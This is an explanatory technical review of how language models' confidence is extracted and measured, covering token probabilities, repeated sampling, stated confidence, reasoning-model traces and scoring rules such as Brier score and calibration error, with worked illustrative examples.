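# Calibration and confidence as measures of reasoning in language models

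## What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly, is the usual measure of these systems. It counts each answer only as right or wrong, which leaves out other information in the model's output. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, it can state how likely its answer is to be right, and it may answer differently when someone asks the same question again. Graded measures use this information. The best known is calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, if a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Some researchers use graded measures to find out when to trust a model's answers. Others use them to compare models with people, or as evidence about how a model arrives at its answers, which is much harder to establish.

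### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function named softmax then turns the scores $u_i$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

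$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

"All" comes out at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. These are token probabilities.

A program generates text by picking one token, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come up on about a third of the draws. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so sampling is nearly greedy. At 10, the probabilities of the four words lie between 0.23 and 0.27, so they are almost equally likely.

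Temperature never changes the ranking of the words, though, so "All" stays the most likely. If this were a test question and the program always picked the most likely word, the model would get the same mark whether it gave "All" a probability of 0.95 or 0.27.

Researchers mostly work with the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less likely tokens, such as about −0.8 for "all" and −2.5 for "that". The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their log-probabilities add. The log-probability of the answer "Charles Darwin" is that of "Charles" plus that of "Darwin" when it follows "Charles".

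Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to raise the log-probability of the token that actually came next at each position in a very large body of text. This is a reason to expect token probabilities to carry information, since a model that assigned 0.9 to continuations that occur half the time would do worse on this objective than one that assigned them 0.5. But the objective rewards predicting what people wrote, which is sometimes false.

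Jurafsky and Martin describe two more stages of training. Instruction tuning continues the same kind of training on instructions paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing the text. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, usually with a human label for the better one, to train the model towards the kind that people prefer. This last objective does not require the model's probabilities to match frequencies.

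Many current systems are also reasoning models, which *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes as models that write out explicit working, often many steps long, before the final answer. This working is called the reasoning trace. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained a first version of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by trial and error, with automatic rewards for reaching a correct result and for putting the working between the prescribed markers. Neither reward depended on whether the steps were sound. A trace also makes token probabilities harder to interpret, because the model computes the probability of its final answer given the whole trace. If the trace ends with 12 as the result, "12" is a very probable next token, even if the earlier steps switched between different answers.

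### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to each right answer and 30% to each wrong one. Model B assigns 70% to all ten. Their accuracy is the same, but only A's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. Calling A "sure when it is right" is shorthand for this pattern and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

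The difference matters to anyone who uses the answers. Someone with time to check only three would check A's three least confident answers and catch every error. B's confidence figures don't help them choose which answers to check, and checking three at random would catch 0.9 errors on average.

A and B differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, as do Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A scores 1 and B scores 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

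The order reverses on calibration. B is perfectly calibrated because its 70% answers are right 70% of the time. A is miscalibrated at both ends, since its 90% answers are always right and its 30% answers are always wrong, yet most users would prefer it. If B had put 95% on every answer, it would have been overconfident by 25 points with the same accuracy.

Calibration is a property of the long run, so ten questions are far too few to establish it in practice. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, point out that giving a probability of 0.7 to one statement that turns out false does not discredit a judge. But if a judge gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge's probabilities.

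Real models tend to fall somewhere between A and B. Steyvers and Peters show results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on multiple-choice exam questions. Its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.778, well above guessing, but its confidence was higher than its accuracy. They also warn that AUROC tends to change with accuracy, so in comparisons between models, one can seem better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones when it is only better at the task.

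### Weather forecasts and flashed words

These ideas are older than language models. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number for the forecaster's degree of certainty. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, across 1,951 predictions, those he had marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time and those he had marked "doubtful" 78.7%. The American meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to hedge by announcing something other than what they believed. He also recognized the problem with model B. A forecaster who gives the long-run rate of rain every day can match the frequencies very well, but Brier observed that such a match does not make forecasts useful. The most useful forecasts give probabilities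 near 0 or 1.

Psychologists studied calibration by asking people how confident they were in their answers. In a 1957 experiment, Adams flashed words at people under gradually brighter light and asked them to write down each word with a percentage, which he defined as the share of answers at that level that they expected to get right. His subjects were underconfident, perhaps because they knew they would see the same word again. Most later experiments found the opposite. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues reported overconfidence in most tasks, with weather forecasters as the notable exception. In one year of rain forecasts by the United States Weather Bureau, the stated probabilities for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.03. Years of daily practice may explain the forecasters' good calibration, though the evidence on training was thin at the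 time.

### Truth and people as yardsticks

Both traditions judged confidence against the truth, such as whether it rained or whether the word was right. Researchers now also compare language models with people. They ask whether a model hesitates where people do, makes the same mistakes, and varies its answers as a group of people would. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish "human-level" performance, which means matching or beating people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which means resembling people in errors, uncertainty and spread of answers. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like, and a program that makes human-like errors could still be less accurate than people.

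Calibration can conflict with accurate imitation of people. In a 1962 study by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, undergraduates judged from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. They were right 70% of the time, but their average confidence was 78%. A model that imitated those students perfectly would therefore be overconfident by eight percentage points.

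For some questions, the correct answer is in doubt. Ying and colleagues had 117 people rate items from nine published tests, in which each item had a single official answer. One item asks how supportive the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is, and the official answer is "unsupportive". People rated it 69 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 100 is definitely supportive, and their ratings varied widely. A model that answered "supportive" would be marked wrong despite agreeing with most of the people. Human answers seem to be the better standard for questions like this, but Ying and colleagues accept that copying human error may do harm when the task is a proof or a computer program.

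It is easy to overstate how closely models resemble people, because a model can reproduce the direction of a human effect and little else. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models and compared the results with human data from earlier studies. In one task, the 2-back, the subject sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People are more likely to report a false match for a lure, a non-matching letter chosen to invite that mistake, than for an ordinary non-matching letter. The models show the same effect, so a researcher who tested only for that would conclude that they resemble people. But the models reported a false match on 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Forgetting in the human sense can hardly be the reason, because the models had all the earlier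 letters in view.

Hou and colleagues also measured confidence on two-choice general knowledge questions. The models' stated confidence, in words or numbers, had an average AUROC of 0.573, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, compared with 0.714 for people. Token probabilities did about as well as people's confidence. The same models can therefore look poor or respectable on the same questions, depending on which measure of confidence a researcher uses. The models were all open-weight, and nearly all of them answered without a reasoning trace, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

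### From behaviour to reasoning

Token probabilities, stated confidence and the spread of repeated answers measure a model's behaviour, so a claim about its reasoning needs a further argument. Ying and colleagues trace this point to the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine cognitive processing. They connect it with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. Evidence that two systems give similar answers bears mostly on the problem they solve.

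Model A's confidence figures could have come from reasoning or from memory. It may have worked through the ten problems and detected where its working was unreliable. Or seven of the questions, with their answers, may have been in its training data, and it put a high probability on text it had been trained on. Both would produce 90% on the right answers and 30% on the wrong ones, so inferring reasoning from these figures could easily be a mistake. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that it is especially pressing for abstract abilities such as "reasoning".

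A model's written reasoning trace is more behaviour, like its answer, and may not show how the model reached that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) asks researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether they reflect the information the model relied on, instead of assuming it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) supports this request. It examined 697 traces from counting tasks that models had got wrong, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the visible working. Some traces stopped short or contradicted the answer, and in others the model endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. Some correct answers did not follow from the visible working either. For some commercial models, the visible trace is also only a summary of a hidden one.

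A better argument requires intervening on the model's internal activity. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* to support a limited claim, that a model's confidence affects whether it answers a question. They first recorded how confident models were on four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, abstention, which means declining to answer. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Because this was only a correlation, they then intervened in one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took its average internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference to the model's activity while it handled new questions. The model abstained less often when they added this difference and more often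 when they subtracted it.

The result is good evidence that confidence affects what the model does, at least when this model chooses between answering and abstaining. The experiment did not test whether anything similar guides a model through a long deduction.

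## How a confidence is obtained from a language model

Researchers can obtain a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the possible answers, from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, from a confidence rating the model writes, or from a separate check on the answer. These methods can give different results for the same question, so a model has no single confidence figure.

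An example question is "In which city did Mozart die?", with the options Vienna, Salzburg and Prague. The right answer is Vienna, and Salzburg is where he was born. The figures for this question are invented to show how the methods work.

### Probabilities of the answer options

A program shows the model the question, appends one option and adds up the log-probabilities of that option's tokens, then does the same for the other two. Suppose this gives Vienna a probability of 0.30, Salzburg 0.15 and Prague 0.05. The other half of the probability belongs to text that isn't on the list, such as "Wien" or "He died in". The program ignores that half and renormalises, which means dividing each option's probability by the sum for all the options:

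$$P(y_i \mid x, \text{options}) = \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_i$ is an option. The resulting answer distribution is 60% Vienna, 30% Salzburg and 10% Prague.

Renormalising hides how much probability the program discarded. Raw probabilities of 0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0005 would give the same 60%, 30% and 10%, even though the model would hardly ever produce any of the three answers by itself.

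The wording of an option also affects the probability a model gives it. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't an option. This effect is greatest for rare wordings. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one.

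Every extra token multiplies an option's probability by another number below one, so longer options tend to score lower. The usual remedy is to divide an option's log-probability by its number of tokens, but this can introduce a distortion of its own. Suppose "Vienna" is one token and "Salzburg" is two, "Salz" and "burg". After "Salz", the token "burg" is nearly certain, so it barely changes the total but doubles the number of tokens. Salzburg's total of about −1.8 becomes an average of about −0.9 per token, which is higher than Vienna's −1.2.

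To correct for wording, Holtzman and colleagues subtract the log-probability that the option has without the question. They call the result domain conditional pointwise mutual information, or DC-PMI:

$$\text{DC-PMI}(x, y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})$$

The term $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral prompt, which for one of their tests was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is very unlikely after that prompt, so even a small probability after the real question gives it a high score. For the Mozart question, the calculation might look like this:

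| Option | Log-probability with the question | Average per token | Log-probability without the question | DC-PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | −1.2 | −1.2 | −3.0 | 1.8 |
| Salzburg | −1.9 | −0.9 | −4.6 | 2.7 |
| Prague | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

With these figures, DC-PMI picks Salzburg. Adding the question makes Salzburg fifteen times as likely, but Vienna only six times as likely, because Vienna is a more common answer to begin with. DC-PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of an option, and a question about Mozart raises the probability of Salzburg whether or not he died there.

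The results with real models are just as mixed. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, DC-PMI raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the easier part of ARC, another set of school science questions, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the continuation of a passage, DC-PMI scored 53.5% and the average per token scored 77.2%. The choice of formula can therefore change accuracy a lot, and anyone who compares models by their option probabilities has to make it. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, chose DC-PMI for their work on logic problems.

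Labelling the options with letters avoids most of this, because each answer is then a single short label. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this format with Anthropic's models. The largest was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks in the BIG-bench test collection, and calibration generally improved with size. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose the new option too rarely, even with twenty worked examples in the prompt. As they point out, the ordinary format only requires a model to weigh the listed options against each other. A confidence of 60% in Vienna is relative to Salzburg and Prague, and the model might be much worse at judging Vienna alone.

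### Repeated answers

A program can also put the same question to the model several times and count the answers. If it asks ten times without showing the options, and eight of the answers are Vienna, one is Salzburg and one is Prague, the answer consistency is 80%. This method works for any model that returns text, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one.

If the model always replied with one of the three bare city names, the answer frequencies at a temperature of 1 would approach the renormalised probabilities with enough samples. At a temperature of 0.7, a distribution of 60%, 30% and 10% becomes about 69%, 26% and 5%. An estimate from ten draws is also noisy. If the true share is 60%, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 10}$, or about 15 percentage points.

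Free text is harder to count, because "Vienna" and "He died in Vienna" are different strings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a method that first samples several replies, then groups those that mean the same, and finally computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Two replies belong to the same group $c$ if a second program or language model judges that each implies the other. The probability $p(c)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the replies in the group or, more simply, their share of the sample. Semantic entropy is the entropy of these group probabilities, and it is zero when all the replies agree in meaning. For ten replies in groups of eight, one and one, it is 0.64. If all ten were worded differently and were grouped by wording instead of meaning, the entropy would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies.

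Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, though. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one reply and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and so reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

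The size of the advantage depends on how the answers are marked. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ranked 14 methods while changing only the procedure for marking answers correct or incorrect. When they averaged over several language models acting as judges, basic semantic entropy ranked in the top three on 12.5% of the question sets, and a length-adjusted version did so on 56.2%. Picking the most favourable marking procedure could raise the basic version's share to 33.3%, and the share for answer length, a very crude measure of uncertainty, from 31.2% to 56.2%.

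A more basic limitation of consistency is that a model can repeat the same mistake. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in a trivia test from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. On some of the questions it never got right, the model gave many different wrong answers, while on others it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. Confidence measured by consistency is therefore low for the first group, as it should be, but misleadingly high for the second. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and claim only to detect errors that change arbitrarily between samples.

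Steyvers and Peters note a resemblance to Koriat's 2012 theory that people's certainty comes from how consistently candidate answers occur to them. The two ideas developed independently, and the resemblance doesn't show that models and people arrive at their answers in the same way.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the answer is correct. A program then extracts the number from the reply, for example 95% from "Vienna, 95%".

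The same model now has a confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% in the same answer. The 60% is Vienna's share of the probability on three strings, and the 80% is its share of ten replies. The 95% is text that the model generates token by token, just as it generates "Vienna", and the procedure doesn't ensure that it matches the other two figures. Steyvers and Peters suggest that preference alignment may make models less likely to express doubt, because people tend to prefer answers without it.

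Stated confidence is often poor unless a model has been trained to give it. Li and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B for a numerical confidence after each answer on two question sets. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 26.5 percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.594, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, did about as badly.

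For models that write out their reasoning, it also matters when they are asked for their confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before the reasoning trace from confidence after the answer. The first should match the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second should match the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, 40% is the correct confidence beforehand, but 95% could be correct after an attempt that went well, so the change is not a sign of inconsistency.

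### Checking the answer

Kadavath and colleagues combined asking the model with reading its probabilities. After the model answered a question, they showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability of "(A)" as the confidence, which they named P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short.

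They also trained a predictor that uses only the question. They sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and recorded the share that were right. They then added a small extra output to the model and trained it, together with the rest of the network, to predict that share. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, it separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC was only 0.606, but it rose to 0.853 once the training included that kind of task.

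P(IK) could reflect a model's knowledge of itself, or only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability and different training data. Each predictor did somewhat better on its own model than on the other. This is evidence for some self-knowledge, but the effect was small, and much of what P(IK) measures may well be general difficulty.

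### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Asking a model a question won't necessarily reveal knowledge that its probabilities contain. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this on language itself, where the probabilities are the model's most direct output. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a program can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. It can also put the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next, and compare the two verbs' probabilities as the reply.

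Four experiments compared models' replies to prompts with probabilities read directly from the models. They covered six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. In the first experiment, models predicted the last word of a sentence. The second used 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", where only one ending is plausible. The other two used pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. One prompt asked whether a single sentence was good English, and the other asked which of the two was better. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best results nearly every time. The further a task and its prompt were from plain next-word prediction, the less the replies agreed with the direct measurements.

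Hu and Levy conclude only that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. The models they tested are old and small by current standards and were given no worked examples, so the gap may be narrower today. The experiments cover grammar and plausibility, so they don't directly show which method best reveals whether a factual answer is right.

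### Are token probabilities beliefs about the world?

Wagner and Abend (2026, first released in 2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that researchers shouldn't read token probabilities as beliefs at all. They give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text reproduces how often people write "heads", which needn't be 60%. A model meant to predict the toss correctly as often as possible should answer "heads" every time, which is right on 60% of tosses. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" the rest is right on only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. So for the ideal predictor the token probability of "heads" is 1. They argue that researchers should instead ask the model to report the probability of heads, and that the reply should be "60%".

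On this view, much of the published overconfidence in token probabilities is a "category error". Training teaches the model to give its best answer, yet researchers call it overconfident when the probability of giving that answer exceeds the answer's chance of being right. Wagner and Abend apply the same reasoning to Hu and Levy. The model is meant to continue the bare sentence but to make a prediction when given the question, so the two sets of probabilities ought to differ.

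The coin argument is sound, but it doesn't fully explain Hu and Levy's results. A model that put all its probability on the best answer would still rank that answer first, so its choices between two sentences should have been as accurate as a direct comparison of the sentences' probabilities. They were usually less accurate, which means some of the information in the probabilities was missing from the answers.

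Kadavath and colleagues' data also fit poorly with the strongest version of the claim. Their pretrained models had well-calibrated probabilities over lettered options. Wagner and Abend allow for such calibration when the training text reports events faithfully, but expect it only in toy settings. Exam questions printed with their answers probably come close to faithful reporting, and there are many of them. After preference alignment, the probabilities became badly overconfident, as the coin argument implies, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three different tests. If training had moved all the probability to the best guess, no temperature could have restored the differences in confidence. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier training might do damage that temperature can't repair.

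Studies disagree on whether stated probabilities are better than token probabilities. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite 2023 work by Tian and colleagues in which they beat token probabilities. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the reverse when they averaged over 11 models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the token probability of the answer had an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.61 and 0.66 for stated confidence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, token probabilities also did better on both measures, but by a smaller margin. Steyvers and Peters likewise report that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

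Wagner and Abend reply that poor stated probabilities are a fault in today's models that further training can correct, and they may be right. But their argument supports only the conclusion that nobody should assume a token probability of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right without comparing it with actual results, which is narrower than the conclusion they draw. The token probability can still be more informative than the stated one.

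### Does confidence survive rewording?

A usable confidence shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording, but it should change when the answer does. Xia and colleagues tested whether ten ways of measuring confidence have both properties, using four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, for instance by changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They also sampled ten answers per question and compared confidence between answers with the same meaning and between answers with different meanings.

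Most methods passed the first test, robustness to changes in the instructions. Xia and colleagues score this as one minus the typical variation in confidence across instructions, and scores on SciQ ran from 0.89 to 0.99. Stability across paraphrased answers was just as high. The methods did poorly on sensitivity, which is how much more confidence varies between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. No method scored above 0.21 on SciQ, and stated confidence scored 0.03. This is like reporting nearly the same confidence for the Mozart question whether the answer was Vienna or Prague. P(IK) scored zero because it is computed from the question alone.

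A confidence can score well on the standard measures of calibration and discrimination without containing any information about the particular answer, let alone the reasoning behind it. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence based only on the exact difficulty of each question, regardless of the answer. It was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83.

Low sensitivity isn't always a fault. Salzburg and Prague are both wrong answers, so a good method would give both a low confidence, but a method scores higher on sensitivity if its confidence differs between them. Random confidence scored 0.18 in the simulation, as high as most of the real methods, so sensitivity means little unless stability is also high. The robustness test was also mild, since the question itself was never reworded. Xia and colleagues left out answer consistency because their measures need the repeated samples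 for another purpose.

### Reasoning models and hidden probabilities

All of this is harder with a reasoning model, because once its trace has settled on an answer, that answer becomes very probable. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, answered 81.0% of a hard set of mathematics questions correctly. The ECE of its answer tokens was 0.190, exactly its error rate, as it would be if the model had practically 100% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

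Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, investigated the cause using models that answer questions about images. Their score measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a visual mathematics test, the answer probabilities of an Alibaba model that didn't write out its reasoning scored 0.432. For the model's reasoning version, they scored 0.011, although accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.3%. The score for answer consistency rose from 0.345 to 0.767.

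On another test, they then took the 3,900 questions where the final answer also appeared in the trace, masked each appearance there, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model achieved without a trace. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that repeating an answer in the trace inflates its probability, whether or not it is right. The evidence is less clear for mathematics, where masking random words did considerable harm, presumably because the model needed them. When the task was to name a pet's breed, reasoning made consistency worse at ranking answers, as it did the other measures.

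The trace may still contain useful probabilities. When Ma and colleagues averaged the probabilities of every token the model wrote, instead of just those in the answer, ECE fell for all five of their models on all three sets of problems. They suggest that small differences between sound and unsound reasoning add up over a long text. But the average probability of the words in a solution isn't the probability that the solution is right, and a close match can be partly luck. For one model, the average was off by 0.053 on an ordinary set of school problems and by 0.457 on the hard set. A correction learned from as few as 50 marked answers greatly reduced the errors, but it didn't reliably work on other problems or other models, and sometimes made calibration much worse.

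Researchers can use these methods only if they can see the probabilities. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts methods by whether they require a model's internal states, its log-probabilities or only its text, and recommends a text-only method as the practical choice. Commercial interfaces often allow only text-only methods. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. GPT-4, by contrast, exposed no probabilities at first but later did.

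Without access to a model's token probabilities, one can estimate its answer distribution by sampling, but a reasoning model must generate a complete new trace for each sample. It takes about a hundred samples to bring the standard error on a 60% answer down to five percentage points. Rare answers are even harder to estimate, since a wrong answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of sets of ten samples.

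## How confidence is scored against the truth

Whichever method supplies the confidence, each question yields a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Several scores summarise $N$ such pairs, and they can rank the same two models differently.

Models A and B from the earlier example each get seven of ten answers right. Model B still assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Model A is now less extreme, assigning 0.9 to each right answer and 0.4 to each wrong one.

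### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and mark, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

The constant model's squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for each right answer and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for each wrong one, so its score is $(7 \times 0.09 + 3 \times 0.49)/10 = 0.21$. The varied model's squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so its score is $(7 \times 0.01 + 3 \times 0.16)/10 = 0.055$.

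The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. To see why, suppose an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model reports $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence $c$, and $(c-q)^2$ is smallest when $c = q$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the score worse on average.

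Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score were the gap $|c - o|$, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if it reported 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reported certainty. This is one reason researchers often choose the Brier score when they use a confidence score as a training reward.

The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which is $c_i$ if the answer was right and $1 - c_i$ if it was wrong:

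$$\text{Log score} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[o_i \ln c_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

The log score ranks the two models in the same order, with 0.61 for the constant model and 0.23 for the varied model. The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the log score. At 99.99% the Brier penalty barely changes, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2, and at 100% it is infinite. For reasoning models that put nearly all the probability on their final answer, a few mistakes could therefore determine the whole log score. Researchers often prevent this by capping the confidence at a value such as 0.99, but then the result depends on the cap.

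Both rules can also score a whole distribution over answers. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for all the options. In the invented Mozart example, with 60% on Vienna, 30% on Salzburg and 10% on Prague, this gives $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. If Salzburg had the remaining 40%, the Brier score would be 0.32. The log score is 0.51 in both cases, because it uses only the probability of the right answer, Vienna.

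### What the Brier score is made of

Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ holds $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$, and let $a_k$ be the share of them that are right. With $a$ as the overall accuracy, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}$$

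Miscalibration is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and it lowers the score because these differences show that the confidence levels help separate right answers from wrong ones. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is 0.21 for both models.

The constant model has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score is the base-rate uncertainty, 0.21. The varied model has a miscalibration of $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.055$. Its resolution is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, which cancels the base-rate uncertainty.

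The varied model's remaining fault can also be corrected. A user who learned to read its 0.9 as "right" and its 0.4 as "wrong" would bring the score down to 0, while no reinterpretation of the constant model's 0.7 can bring its score below 0.21. But the user would have to learn this from other questions, and Ma and colleagues found that such corrections don't reliably carry over to new problems.

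The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475. That is better than the varied model's score, even though confidence that is the same for every answer can't help anyone choose which answers to check.

### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error looks at miscalibration alone. Since real confidences rarely repeat exactly, a program sorts them into bins, usually of equal width, and compares average confidence $\bar c_b$ with accuracy $a_b$ in each:

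$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - \bar c_b|$$

The root-mean-square version squares the gaps first, so large ones count for more:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b - \bar c_b)^2}$$

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports root-mean-square calibration error. Apart from the binning, this is the square root of the miscalibration term in the Brier score.

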